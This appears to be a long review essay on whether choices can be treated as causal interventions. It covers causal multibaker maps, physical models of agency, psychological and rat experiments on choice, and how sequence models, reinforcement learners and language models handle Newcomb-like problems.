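If determinism is true, the complete state of the world in 1900 is a common cause of the generator's output and the patients' health, so why aren't the two correlated in the doctor's trial? Another puzzle is why causes come before their effects, since physicists think the fundamental laws work equally well in both directions of time.

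*Modeling the Arrows of Time with Causal Multibaker Maps* (Ebtekar and Hutter, 2024) answers both questions for a simplified class of worlds. Each system has a visible state and an endless row of hidden digits. When a system changes, its row shifts by one place, as in the baker's map, and a reversible rule combines the visible state with the digit that has just arrived. At the start, the digits are independent of one another and of everything visible, and each digit is equally likely to take any value.

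In their example, each digit is 0, 1 or 2. System 1 moves along the number line by −1, 0 or 1, depending on its digit. System 2 then records System 1's position, and System 1 moves again. If the two digits are 2 and 0, the history is as follows.

| Time | Digit used | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | – | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Read from top to bottom, this is a random walk and a record of it. Read from bottom to top, System 1 moves from 0 to 1, which is the number stored in System 2. This match is strange because the two systems haven't interacted, and it occurs whatever the digits are. In the forward direction, each new digit is independent of everything visible so far, but in the backward direction the second digit always equals System 1's final position minus System 2's record, plus 1.

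Ebtekar and Hutter prove that the visible states satisfy the Causal Markov Condition for a graph whose arrows all point away from the special starting time. The rule for each change fixes its forward probabilities, whatever happens elsewhere, while its backward probabilities also depend on the other rules and on how the world began. So the generator and the patients can be independent even if they share a distant past, provided they draw on different hidden digits and no visible cause connects them.

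The proof assumes a special initial state, although Ebtekar and Hutter say that any reasonably smooth starting distribution will eventually work. It also applies only to toy worlds. *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics* (2023) suggests that extending such results to real systems would require showing that microscopic details scramble much faster than the visible state changes. Experimenters can randomise treatments, but the proof is still some way from deriving that fact from physics.

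Many physicists and philosophers start instead from the second law of thermodynamics, which says that entropy tends to increase. Ebtekar and Hutter argue that this law alone wouldn't give independence. Suppose that two systems never interact, and each starts with an entropy of 0.5 bits. If each rises to 1 bit and the total rises from 1 to 1.5 bits, all three entropies have increased, yet the systems now share 0.5 bits of information. The causal structure, from which they also derive the second law, rules this out. *The Causal Second Law* (Gyenis, 2026) also starts from causal regularities, and argues that under certain assumptions an associated entropy can't decrease from a robust cause to its effect.

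### The arrow from the gene remains

This result explains why smoking doesn't influence the gene, but it doesn't prevent the gene from influencing smoking. One can build the smoking example in a causal multibaker map with ten-valued digits, where carriers smoke on eight of the ten values and other people smoke on two. Every digit is independent of the entire visible past, but the error is still 0.27 because the gene affects which digits lead a person to smoke.

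Ebtekar and Hutter argue that a model of the whole universe can't include interventions, because nothing outside the universe could change its rules. In a model of a subsystem, interventions can represent influences that the model leaves out. We can treat an agent's own choice as an intervention, like the doctor's random assignments, only if the omitted influences don't also affect the outcome.

The arrow of time doesn't rule out Newcomb's predictor either. Ebtekar and Hutter define a record as a state that reflects an event at another time, no matter how the system in which the event occurs behaves in general. Records of the future are impossible in their worlds, because for any such record, there is some way the system could behave that would make it wrong. A weather forecast isn't a record in this sense, since it depends on knowing how weather develops. The predictor can likewise foresee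 a choice by knowing how the agent makes choices.

They also suggest informally that natural selection favours creatures that imagine each available act as an intervention, estimate the results and do whatever comes out best. This is plausible in most environments. But they add that the imagined alternatives represent competing agents who respond differently to the same situation, and that a creature does best by acting as the most successful of these agents would. In Newcomb's problem, the most successful agents take one box. The evolutionary argument therefore supports the intervention assumption only where nothing in the environment responds to how the agent decides.

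### Causation from the agent's standpoint

Some philosophers think the independence of choices comes from the standpoint of the person choosing. In *The practical arrow*, Price quotes Frank Ramsey's 1929 remark that "my present action is an ultimate and the only ultimate contingency". Ramsey meant that what I do now may be a sign of the past to other people, but to me, while I am deciding, it affects only the probability of the future. He thought the general difference between cause and effect arises from this situation.

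Price illustrates the idea with a woman in Berlin whose choice of a doughnut may be a sign that she grew up there. An admirer might reasonably hope that she will choose it. But it would make no sense for her to choose it in order to have grown up in Berlin, even if she has forgotten where she grew up. Anyone with that aim would choose the doughnut wherever they came from, so the choice would no longer indicate where they grew up.

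Price and the philosopher Peter Menzies developed a theory on which causes are variables that we imagine a deliberating agent controlling, and effects are whatever stays correlated with those variables under that control. Fernandes, in *A Deliberative Approach to Causation*, similarly identifies causal relations with the evidential relations people need when they decide on one thing to achieve another.

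The doughnut argument works because deliberation replaces the old cause of the choice, a taste acquired in childhood. If the agent simply chooses by taste, her choice is still evidence. If something is correlated with the deliberation itself, as the prediction is in Newcomb's problem, deliberating won't break the correlation. Price claims only that this kind of interference matters in some cases, which seems right.

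In *Reflections on the asymmetry of causation*, Jenann Ismael (2023) places more weight on physics, arguing that an objective asymmetry, rooted in the increase of entropy, underlies the causal asymmetry of interventions. As Price reports the view, someone who walks across a beach can expect to leave footprints, and an intelligent agent uses such expectations to choose what to do. Choices are local causes in the sense that they are small parts of the world that leave traces agents can exploit.

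Price replies that this explains why we can affect the future but not why we can't affect the past, since a walk on the beach is also evidence about what came before it. Price thinks the explanation also needs the fact that agents deliberate before they act, so deliberation disrupts only the correlations between an act and what came before it. Price also imagines an angel who sits on a Berliner's shoulder and predicts her actions but has no preferences about them. A mind that stood in the same relation to its own body could observe itself in great detail without being an agent.

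Ismael also rejects the idea that the causes of a choice force it on the agent. *Freedom, compulsion, and causation* defends David Hume's view that people borrow the idea of compulsion from experience and wrongly project it onto regularities in nature. That may make determinism less threatening, but it doesn't remove the error in the smoking case. The gene compels nobody to smoke, but the error formula concerns correlation, not compulsion.

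Schwarz offers an engineering reason for the agent's standpoint. A designer might store the likely effects of each motor command in a robot's database, but leave out what causes the robot to choose it. Otherwise the robot might choose a command because it preferred the past that usually goes with it. With this design, the commands would look like interventions to the robot, even though they have causes. The robot needn't believe that they are random or uncaused, so it can accept determinism. The design is sensible for most purposes, but leaving the causes out of the database doesn't make the choices independent of them.

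### Physical models of agents

Rovelli takes the idea of leaving things out furthest. He holds that calling something an agent means ignoring some of the physical links that lead to its behaviour. A gas heats up when a person compresses it with a piston, or when wind pushes air down a mountain. For someone studying the gas, the person and the wind both count as agents because the causes of their behaviour don't matter. An independent agent, such as a human being, is one whose internal workings are too complex for us to reconstruct.

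Rovelli's model of such an agent has very few ingredients. A hot system occasionally touches a cold one made of $N$ parts. Each contact usually passes some heat to one of the parts, which stays warmer than the others for a while. The large-scale history is the same up to the contact and then branches in $N$ possible ways. Finding out which part warmed up provides $\log_2 N$ bits of information, and Rovelli argues that an increase in entropy has to pay for them:

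$$\log_2 N<\Delta S.$$

If a contact produces 5 bits of entropy, the agent can choose among fewer than 32 alternatives. It can't choose at all if there is no difference in temperature.

The model shows how a choice can affect the future and not the past without breaking any physical laws. It assumes that entropy was low in the past. It uses no beliefs, desires or expected utilities, so a hot stone dropped among cold ones would seem to fit it too. Rovelli says that a chess computer's rules fully determine its move at the large scale, so the choice itself needs no increase in entropy. Ebtekar and Hutter also treat a decision as the output of an algorithm and don't require it to be random. Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti (2023), in *A minimalist account of agency in physics*, class Rovelli's notion of agency as weak and look for a middle position.

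*Physical grounds for causal perspectivalism* (Milburn and Shrapnel, 2020) gives a richer model, in which a causal agent is a machine that uses a low-entropy source of energy to stay out of thermal equilibrium. The world does work on the machine's sensors, and its actuators do work on the world. Its memory records what both have done, and its learning system finds correlations between the two sets of records.

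Their simplest machine fires particles at a small energy barrier. Low-energy particles bounce back, while high-energy ones cross the barrier and never return. At first, the machine fires both types equally often. Its learning system gets a reward whenever a particle returns, so the machine gradually shifts to firing low-energy particles. If it ends up firing them 95% of the time, the entropy of its choices falls from 1 bit to about 0.29 bits, and this reduction requires energy from the machine's energy source.

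An outside observer who can't see the records sees only that the system's entropy has fallen and that it now heats its surroundings less. Milburn and Shrapnel say that causal relations appear only from the inside, as relations between the actuator and sensor records that the learning system represents. In *Causal asymmetry from the perspective of a causal agent* (2021), Evans, Milburn and Shrapnel use a model of this type to answer the objection that agent-based theories make causation depend on human beings.

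The machine correctly learns how much a particle's energy matters because its early choices are random and independent of the barrier's height. If warm weather both made it fire high-energy particles and lowered the barrier, it would overestimate the effect of the particle's energy. The difference between sensors and actuators gives the machine a direction from acting to sensing, but the independence of its choices from the barrier's height comes from how it chooses what to fire.

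### Could an agent be purely quantum?

Quantum mechanics might supply choices without correlated causes, but Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025) argue in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* that a purely quantum system can't do the rest of an agent's job. No measurement or contact with its surroundings has pushed such a system into definite, classical states. To be an agent in their sense, a system must build a model of the world, use it to evaluate alternative acts, and reliably perform the one with the highest expected utility.

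The first two requirements involve copying. The agent copies information from the world into its model, and then needs a copy of the model for each act it considers. But no quantum process can copy an arbitrary unknown state. Suppose that a machine correctly copies the states 0 and 1. Quantum processes are linear, so if the machine receives a superposition $\alpha|0\rangle+\beta|1\rangle$, it produces

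$$\alpha|00\rangle+\beta|11\rangle,$$

whereas two true copies would be

$$\alpha^2|00\rangle+\alpha\beta|01\rangle+\alpha\beta|10\rangle+\beta^2|11\rangle.$$

These match only if $\alpha$ or $\beta$ is zero. Approximate copying is possible. The best method gives each of two copies a fidelity of 5/6, where 1 is perfect and a random guess averages 1/2. As the number of copies grows, the fidelity falls towards 2/3.

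Adlam and colleagues then suppose that the environment supplies as many perfect copies as the agent wants. The agent can now test its options, but linearity also stops it from reliably acting on the results. In one example, the agent wants a particle to be in state 0 and can either leave it alone or swap 0 and 1. A test would find the particle in state 0 with probability 0.75, so the agent should leave it alone. A circuit that deliberates by trying both options on copies and using the results to control its act succeeds with probability only 0.625.

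The problem disappears if the agent knows that every particle will be definitely 0 or definitely 1. It can then copy states freely and choose correctly every time. Large objects are usually in a similar condition because they constantly interact with their surroundings, which favours a particular set of states through a process called decoherence. Adlam and colleagues conclude that agents need substantial classical resources, even in a fundamentally quantum world.

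The argument depends on their definition of agency. They don't count a device that could reset any particle to 0 as an agent, because it would achieve its goal without deliberating. By contrast, *Do qubits dream of entangled sheep?* (2020) treats systems with quantum memories as observers and agents, and suggests that ignoring them may be an oversight. But for agents that compare options as decision theory describes, the case for classical resources is strong. Quantum events could still supply such an agent with randomness. A predictor could also copy the classical information that the agent copies to deliberate.

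## Do people, animals and learning machines choose as if intervening?

How an agent reasons, how it behaves, and whether its choices are independent of their surroundings are separate questions, and a single experiment rarely answers more than one. For example, a smoker can think of lighting a cigarette as an intervention even if a gene is influencing the choice, and a rat can behave just as the intervention assumption predicts only because its paws are busy.

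### Advice about household chores

The psychologists York Hagmayer and Steven Sloman proposed that people use causal graphs to decide, and think of their own choices as interventions. *Decision makers conceive of their choices as interventions* (2009) reports four experiments in support of this. In one scenario, 82 of 100 men who help with the household chores are in good health, compared with 32 of 100 who don't. A friend who wants to be healthier asks whether he should start doing chores. Some participants read that chores are good exercise. Others read that men who care about equality also tend to care about their health, so they both do chores and eat better.

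The statistics are the same in both versions, so someone who conditioned on the friend doing chores would recommend them either way. But participants recommended chores far more often when the chores themselves improved health. The last two experiments compared choices with interventions directly, and participants treated the two similarly.

Saito and Shimazaki (2010), in *Causal reasoning in decision making*, asked people to estimate probabilities after a deliberate choice, an intervention or an observation, in cases where two variables share a common cause. The estimates for choices resembled those for interventions, but they didn't change with the prevalence of the common cause, although they should have. In the smoking example, an intervention to smoke leaves the probability of cancer at 0.34 if 30% of people carry the gene, but at 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58 if 60% do. People seem to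 recognise that a choice isn't evidence about its usual causes, without working out the resulting probability.

### Choosing a fertiliser

Hagmayer and Sloman told their participants what caused what, whereas Nichols and Danks (2007), in *Decision Making Using Learned Causal Structures*, had 48 students work it out themselves. The students watched a series of plants, some of which had received one or both of two fertilisers, then chose one fertiliser to apply and earned $1 if the plant flowered.

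When only one fertiliser had any effect, 45 of the 48 students chose it. When both worked but one was much stronger, 39 chose the stronger one. Most students chose well, but they were worse at describing what they had learned. Asked to rate each fertiliser from −100 (always prevents flowering) to +100 (always produces it), they gave the weaker one an average of −10, although it raised the chance of flowering by 20 percentage points.

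In a further test, 16 of the students could apply either fertiliser or nitrogen. Fertiliser had a 3/4 chance of adding nitrogen to the soil, and nitrogen had a 4/5 chance of making the rose flower. Success paid $3 with fertiliser and $1 with nitrogen. The average payoff was therefore 0.75 × 0.8 × $3 = $1.80 for fertiliser and 0.8 × $1 = $0.80 for nitrogen, although nitrogen was more likely to succeed. Eleven of the 16 chose fertiliser.

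These results show that people can use what they have learned about causes to make choices for money. But they don't show that people intervene instead of conditioning. Nothing in these examples influenced both the fertiliser and the flowers, so conditioning and intervening give the same probabilities.

### Buying dollars or euros

The two calculations give different results in *Causality in Solving Economic Problems* (Robinson, Sloman and colleagues, 2010). The researchers recruited 116 undergraduates and excluded five. In one scenario, a participant works for the Bank of Japan and must buy dollars or euros, while a competitor faces the same choice. The participant's payoffs are as follows.

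| | Competitor buys dollars | Competitor buys euros |
|---|---|---|
| Buy dollars | $1 billion | $50 million |
| Buy euros | $1.2 billion | $100 million |

Euros pay more whatever the competitor does, but the participant learns that the competitor's choice has matched theirs 90% of the time. Conditioning on this gives dollars an expected value of 0.9 × $1 billion + 0.1 × $50 million = $905 million, and euros an expected value of 0.1 × $1.2 billion + 0.9 × $100 million = $210 million.

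In some problems, the competitor sees the participant's choice before making their own, so the participant can influence them. In others, both choose independently using the same economic data. Someone who treats the choice as an intervention should buy dollars in the first kind of problem and euros in the second. On average, participants took the option that pays more whatever the competitor does 51% of the time when they could influence the competitor, and 64% of the time when they couldn't.

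The difference is in the direction that Hagmayer and Sloman's theory predicts, but small. In over a third of the choices in the second situation, participants gave up money for no causal benefit, and in about half of those in the first, they ignored their influence over the competitor. The differences were much larger among people whose written explanations made their causal assumptions clear. In problems that didn't specify causes, participants who assumed a common cause took the dominant option (the one that pays more either way) 94% and 82% of the time in the two scenarios. Those who assumed they could influence the competitor took it 12% and 4% of the time.

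Participants wrote these explanations after choosing, so some may have been justifying choices they had made for other reasons. Robinson and colleagues also varied whether the competitor moved at the same time or later, but this made no significant difference. Going first alone didn't lead participants to infer that they could influence the competitor.

### People facing Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem gives people a stronger reason to condition, because the predictor is almost always right. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reviews three older surveys and reports two new experiments. In 1974, readers of *Scientific American* sent in their answers after reading an article that gave arguments for both choices. MacCrimmon and Larson ran the first controlled study in 1979. In 1992, Shafir and Tversky replaced the mysterious predictor with a computer program that used a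 database of earlier choices, which made it clearer that the choice couldn't affect the prediction.

The new experiments used a game show. The host offers $1,000, and a machine has already put $1 million in the contestant's bank account if it predicted that they would refuse. The machine has made 2 million predictions without an error. Refusing the $1,000 corresponds to taking one box, and accepting it to taking both.

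| Study | People | Chose the equivalent of one box |
|---|---|---|
| *Scientific American*, 1974 | 652 | 74% |
| MacCrimmon and Larson, 1979 | 19 | 89% |
| Shafir and Tversky, 1992 | 40 | 65% |
| Game show, first experiment | 99 | 85% |
| Game show, second experiment | 92 | 34% |

In the second experiment, the researchers added a sentence explaining that the machine uses information it collected before the show. They also asked participants what they would receive if the machine were wrong, whereas in the first experiment they had asked only about correct predictions. They think the questions about wrong predictions mattered more than the added sentence, because Shafir and Tversky had also explained how their predictor worked and most of their participants still took one box. They suggest that people tacitly treat a very strong correlation as causal, and that thinking about wrong predictions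 makes them less likely to do so.

That is plausible, but the experiments also recruited people from different websites, and none changed only the questions. Each excluded about 71% of its recruits, mostly for failing checks of attention or understanding. The results do show that a small change in presentation can reverse the majority's choice. None of these surveys should be used on its own as evidence that people are naturally causal or evidential decision theorists.

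The researchers also asked participants to imagine waking up the next morning with no memory of their choice. Causal decision theorists often say that they would take both boxes but would be glad to learn that they had taken only one, because that would be a sign that they were rich. In the second experiment, 56 of the 61 people who accepted the $1,000 said they would prefer to learn that they had accepted it. If they trusted the machine, learning this would be bad news, since it would suggest that they had $1,000 instead of $1 million. They may still have been treating their bank balance as fixed, although the question was only about evidence, or they may have wanted to have done what they thought was right. Either way, they made the choice CDT recommends without distinguishing, as its defenders do, between the better choice and the better news.

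### Forearms in cold water

Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, tested whether people choose acts that are signs of good outcomes but don't cause them. They asked 38 undergraduates to keep a forearm in circulating cold water for as long as they could bear, once before exercising and once after. Before the second immersion, the students heard a made-up account of two types of heart, one associated with a longer life. Some heard that people with this healthier type can bear cold water for longer after exercise, and others heard that they can bear it for less time.

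Keeping an arm in water can't change which type of heart a person has. Yet 27 of the 38 students changed their tolerance in the direction they had heard was a sign of a healthy heart. Only nine admitted trying to. The students who denied trying were much more likely to conclude that they had the healthy type.

This seems to contradict Hagmayer and Sloman, but the students could have reasoned causally about deliberate choices while their behaviour followed the correlation. Their denials suggest they saw that deliberately changing their tolerance would be no evidence about their heart, since the result was good news only if they hadn't produced it on purpose. People who treat their choices as interventions should see the same thing.

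Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010), in *Self-deception requires vagueness*, tested this explanation by having people track dots on a screen. Participants learned that going fast was a sign of either high or low intelligence. They adjusted their speed to get the flattering result only when feedback on their performance was vague. Exact feedback made it harder for them to regard a deliberate change in speed as something that just happened.

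Mijović-Prelec and Prelec (2010), in *Self-deception as self-signalling*, explain such behaviour with two mental processes, one that selects what a person does and another that draws conclusions from it. If the second process doesn't have access to the reasons for the selection, people can choose an act because of what it will seem to reveal. In their experiment, paying people could make them deceive themselves repeatedly when sorting items into categories, and the amount of self-deception depended on the incentives.

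Expectation could also explain the cold-water result. A student who assumed they were healthy, and expected healthy people to feel less pain after exercise, might have felt less pain. In that case the denials were honest and there was no choice to explain.

That explanation doesn't work for Quattrone and Tversky's other experiment, in which 315 people imagined being able to vote in an election. Some read that the result would depend on how many supporters of each party voted, and others that it would depend on voters who supported neither party. One more vote would have the same effect in both cases, but more participants said they would vote in the first, where a supporter's decision to vote was a sign that similar people would vote too.

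Saying that one will vote is a clear and deliberate choice, so people can't easily pretend that it just happened. This makes the voting finding harder to reconcile with the view that people consistently treat choices as interventions. The two sets of findings conflict if each is meant to describe everything people do, but they are compatible if people usually reason causally when the causes are plain and sometimes act on a correlation when it offers hope or reassurance.

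### Aiming with an unsteady hand

In the experiments so far, participants could easily carry out their choices. In *Statistical decision theory and the selection of rapid, goal-directed movements* (2003), Julia Trommershäuser, Laurence Maloney and Michael Landy studied people who couldn't be sure of doing what they intended. To win money, participants had to touch a small green target on a screen within a fraction of a second. A red penalty region lay next to the target or overlapped it. At that speed, people's fingers land a few millimetres from where they aim, so participants could choose an aim point but not where they touched. In Jeffrey's terms, each aim point is a probability distribution over acts.

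A simplified version with invented numbers shows what the best player would do. The target is a strip 18 mm wide, worth 100 points. Touching its left half, or the 9 mm to the left of the strip, carries a penalty of 500 points, so a touch in the left half gets both the reward and the penalty. If the player's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 mm, the average scores are as follows.

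| Aim point, to the right of the target's centre | Chance of hitting the target | Chance of a penalty | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 mm | 0.98 | 0.50 | −152 |
| 4.5 mm | 0.87 | 0.13 | 22 |
| 7.4 mm | 0.66 | 0.03 | 49 |
| 9 mm | 0.50 | 0.01 | 44 |

The best aim point is 7.4 mm to the right, close to the edge of the target. A player with a steadier hand, whose errors have a standard deviation of 2 mm, should aim only 5.2 mm to the right and will average 95 points. So good players need to account for both the penalty and their own errors.

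The participants aimed further from the penalty region when the penalty was larger or the region overlapped more of the target, and their scores were close to the best possible given how unsteady their movements were. They are unlikely to have calculated probabilities in the time available, so this is evidence about their behaviour, not their conscious reasoning.

The result counts against the known-options assumption as a description of skilled movement. Someone who assumed they could touch whatever point they chose would aim anywhere in the right half of the target, including next to the penalty region. But the result doesn't test the intervention assumption. The tremor in a player's finger is unrelated to where the computer draws the penalty region, so conditioning on an aim point and intervening to set it give the same scores.

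### Rats and a lever

Rats can't explain their choices, so researchers have to infer their reasoning from what they do. Blaisdell, Sawa and colleagues (2006), in *Causal Reasoning in Rats*, taught rats that a light comes before a tone and, separately, that the same light comes before food. The natural causal graph is

tone ← light → food

A rat that hears the tone has some reason to think the light has come on and to expect food. If the rat causes the tone by pressing a lever, the tone is no longer a sign of the light, so the rat has no reason to expect food.

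Blaisdell and colleagues used 32 male rats in the first experiment. For some, pressing a newly installed lever produced the tone. Others heard the tone regardless of what they pressed. The rats that produced the tone put their noses into the food tray less often than the others did. When the sound was one that had come directly before food, it didn't matter whether the rats had caused it. Pressing the lever also didn't reduce their searching when they had learned a chain in which the tone came before the light and the light before food. One would expect this pattern if the rats understood the difference between seeing and doing, and Blaisdell and colleagues concluded that existing theories of learning by association couldn't explain it.

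Dwyer, Starns and Honey (2009), in *"Causal reasoning" in rats*, proposed a simpler explanation called response competition. A rat can't press a lever and search a food tray at the same time, so it may search less just after pressing the lever because it is still busy with it. Their experiment replicated the main finding and also measured how often the rats pressed the lever, which is irrelevant under the causal explanation.

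If pressing always interfered equally with searching, it should have done so for every sound. The explanation therefore has to add that some sounds draw rats to the food tray strongly enough to overcome the interference. In *Re-assessing causal accounts of learnt behavior in rats*, Burgess, Dwyer and Honey (2012) returned to the comparison between the common cause and the chain, testing how rats responded to a cue with and without a lever press before it. This is the right comparison because the rats use the same paws and the same tray in both.

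The finding about the rats' behaviour is more secure than the claim that they reason with causal graphs. A lever press was certainly independent of the light, because the experimenters wired the lever to the tone and not to the light. The press was therefore an intervention on the tone, and a rat that stops searching after causing the tone is behaving correctly, whatever its reason.

### Models that learn from their own choices

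A sequence model is a program that learns to predict the next item in a series from the items before it. Language models are the best-known example. A sequence model trained on records of what experts saw and did can also act, by predicting what an expert would do next and doing that.

In *Shaking the foundations* (2021), Pedro Ortega and colleagues explain how a model trained on records of experts' choices can go wrong. If the experts knew something that the records don't show, their choices are evidence about it. Once the model adds its own choices to the record, it wrongly treats them as evidence too, as if an expert had made them. Ortega and colleagues call the resulting errors delusions.

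Two slot machines can illustrate the problem. The better machine pays out 60% of the time and the other 40%. Experts know which is better and play it 95% of the time. A model that starts with even odds on which machine is better will play left with probability 0.5. If it plays left and loses, the loss is mild evidence against the left machine and should lower the probability that it is the better one from 0.5 to 0.4. But an expert is 19 times as likely to play left if the left machine is better, so conditioning on the choice as well as the loss gives odds of 19 × 2/3, or about 12.7 to 1, in favour of the left machine. The table shows what happens if the model keeps playing left and losing.

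| Losses in a row on the left machine | Probability that left is better, conditioning on the choices | Probability that left is better, treating the choices as interventions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.994 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.9995 | 0.23 |

The model's confidence rises with every loss. The middle column would be right for someone watching an expert, whose persistence is good evidence that the machine is worth playing, but it is wrong for a model that picked the left machine at random.

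The remedy is to treat each choice as an intervention once the model has made it, so that the model learns only from the results. This requires knowing which items in the record are the model's own choices and what they can affect. Ortega and colleagues show that a model can learn to do this if its training signals differ for choices and observations. It learns to predict what happened when it observes something, and what the expert would have done instead when it makes a choice. Its own choice stays in the record, but the training no longer teaches the model to treat it as evidence of what the expert knew.

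This is the reverse of the smoking example, where treating the choice as an intervention made the forecast wrong. Here the forecast is wrong unless it treats the choice as an intervention, because the model chooses with a random number generator unconnected to the slot machines. *Shaking the foundations* adds that delusions don't arise where no hidden factor influences both the recorded choices and the observations, and that many practical tasks may be close to this. For example, conditioning is harmless if the records show everything the experts knew.

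### Rewards that depend on the policy

Reinforcement learners don't need records of experts, since they try options and keep track of the rewards. A simple learner stores an estimated value for each option. After each reward $r$ for taking option $a$, it moves the estimate by a small fraction $\alpha$ of the error:

$$Q_{\text{new}}(a)=Q(a)+\alpha\,[r-Q(a)].$$

The learner usually takes the option with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another. This rule doesn't involve causes, so we might expect the learner to behave like an evidential decision theorist.

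*Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) gave standard learners a version of Newcomb's problem in which a robot decides whether to carry out a repair. They learned to maximise expected utility, which the paper attributes to their maximising accumulated reward. In the standard two-box version, if the predictor foresees each individual choice with 99% accuracy, a learner will learn to take one box, because that pays far more on average.

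But a predictor may know only the learner's policy. Let the policy take one box with probability $\pi$, and let the predictor run a separate copy of it, with its own random numbers, to make the prediction. The average rewards are

$$Q(\text{one})=1{,}000{,}000\,\pi,\qquad Q(\text{both})=1{,}000{,}000\,\pi+1{,}000.$$

Taking both boxes now pays $1,000 more than taking one, whatever the policy is. A learner that almost always takes one box will receive the extra $1,000 on the rare occasions when it takes both, and will change its policy. The only policy it can settle on is taking both, which earns about $1,000 each time, although always taking one box would earn $1 million each time.

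In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, James Bell and colleagues (2021) prove that a learner that estimates the values of options can't converge to a policy that isn't ratifiable. A policy is ratifiable if every option it ever takes is best, given how the environment responds to that policy. In a version of Newcomb's problem where the predictor uses a copy of the learner's policy, always taking one box is the best policy, but it isn't ratifiable, so the learner can't converge to it.

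The theorem describes the behavior learners converge to, and they can behave differently before they converge. Suppose a learner takes one box 90% of the time for 1,000 rounds and 10% of the time for the next 1,000. If it averages over all 2,000 rounds, taking one box will seem to pay $820,000 and taking both will seem to pay $181,000, because most of its one-box choices came from the period when the predictor usually expected them. The learner's policy at the time is a common cause of its choice and the prediction, so its record contains the same sort of misleading correlation as a survey of smokers. The correlation disappears once the policy stops changing.

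Bell and colleagues prove that a ratifiable policy always exists in their setting, but that learners normally can't converge to it in some environments. In Death in Damascus, suppose the traveller goes to Aleppo with probability $p$ and Death runs a copy of the traveller's policy. With the earlier payoffs, staying is worth $100p$ and going is worth $100(1-p)-8$, which are equal only at $p=0.46$. A learner that nearly always takes the option it currently values most can't keep to this mixture. As it comes to favour one city, Death goes there more often, so the other city starts to look better.

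Other environments respond to what the agent would have done in a different situation. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes one that runs a copy of the agent on an altered history, in which all its past rewards were zero. The agent gets a reward of 1 if the copy makes the same choice and −1 if it doesn't, so the environment rewards it for ignoring rewards. An agent that ignores rewards only because it has noticed this pattern may still do badly, because the copy sees only zeros, can't notice the pattern, and may choose differently. To do well, the agent must not let its rewards affect its choices, even as evidence that it should ignore them.

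*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) changes what learners assume about their environments. Its agents consider a range of possible environments without assigning a single probability to each, and choose the policy with the best guaranteed result. The paper uses Newcomb's problem to argue that causal and evidential agents both misrepresent the causal structure of their environment. This criticism applies when the predictor copies the agent's policy, because the policy then influences both the prediction and the choice, and a learner that compares only individual choices leaves out this influence.

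### Language models on Newcomb-like problems

Researchers can ask a language model how it reasons, which they can't do with a rat or a simple reinforcement learner. *A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems* (2024), by Caspar Oesterheld, Emery Cooper and colleagues, contains two sets of questions. One set asks things on which all decision theorists agree, such as what EDT recommends in a particular case. The other asks what the agent should do when the theories disagree. Models that did better on the first set also tended to give answers more favourable to EDT, and the views a model expressed were fairly consistent across different types of question.

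Those models are now old, and the link between ability and attitude may not hold in newer ones. The answers are also evidence only of a model's stated choices. Training text includes decades of argument about Newcomb's problem, so a model could give a philosopher's answer to the familiar puzzle but choose differently when its rewards depend on a prediction that isn't labelled as one.

Finding out whether a model's choices are independent of a predictor's is easier than finding out how the model reasons. Two copies of a model that receive the same prompt compute the same probabilities for what to write next. If each copy always writes the most probable answer, they will make the same choice. If each instead cooperates with probability 0.9, using separate random numbers, they will agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. An observer who already knows that the probability of cooperating is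 0.9 learns nothing about one copy's choice from seeing the other's. But a copy that doesn't know its own probabilities can still learn something about the other's choice from its own.

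## How can a decision be represented as having causes?

When two copies of a program make the same choice, the program is a common cause of both choices, and a causal graph can show this with an arrow from the program to each choice. It is less clear how one of the copies should use the graph to decide what to do. It makes the intervention assumption if it deletes the arrow into its own choice, and it follows evidential decision theory (EDT) if it keeps the arrow and conditions on the choice.

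Several formalisms add detail to the causal graph to better represent a decision's causes. Some separate what an agent intends from what it does, and others add the beliefs, rule or program that produces the choice. Nearly all still have a variable that the agent sets from outside the model.

### Influence diagrams

Decision analysts often draw a problem as an influence diagram, a graph with a circle for each uncertain quantity and a square for each decision. In *Influence Diagrams*, Howard and Matheson (2005) use a square for any variable that the decision maker controls. An arrow into a square shows what the agent will know when choosing. For example, an arrow from the weather forecast to the umbrella decision means that the person will have seen the forecast, not that the forecast will make them take the umbrella.

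Only the circles in a diagram have probabilities. The squares represent decisions, which are set from outside the diagram. In the smoking example, a diagram can show that a smoker has seen the result of a genetic test, but it can't show that 80% of carriers smoke, because that would give the decision to smoke a probability.

### Dawid's regime indicators

In *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (2020), the statistician Philip Dawid adds a variable called a regime indicator to a graph, so that the graph covers both what people do when left alone and what would happen if someone intervened. For a treatment that a patient either gets or doesn't get, the indicator has three values. One imposes the treatment, one withholds it, and the third, "idle", means that the treatment goes to whoever would have had it anyway.

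Dawid's example is someone with a headache who is deciding whether to take aspirin, using data about other people. Evening headaches last longer than morning ones, and people may be more inclined to take aspirin for them. The graph is

regime → aspirin taken ← aspirin intended ← time of day → duration

with another arrow from the aspirin taken to the duration. In the idle regime, people take aspirin if and only if they intended to. In the other two regimes, their intentions make no difference to what they take.

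Suppose half of all headaches come in the evening and half in the morning. Evening headaches last 5 hours without aspirin and 4 with it, and morning headaches last 2 hours without it and 1 with it. People intend to take aspirin for 80% of evening headaches and 20% of morning ones. The average durations are as follows.

| Regime | With aspirin | Without aspirin |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | 3.4 hours | 2.6 hours |
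| Imposed from outside | 2.5 hours | 3.5 hours |

Aspirin shortens every headache by an hour, but people who take it have longer headaches than people who don't. Someone who looked only at that comparison would not take aspirin.

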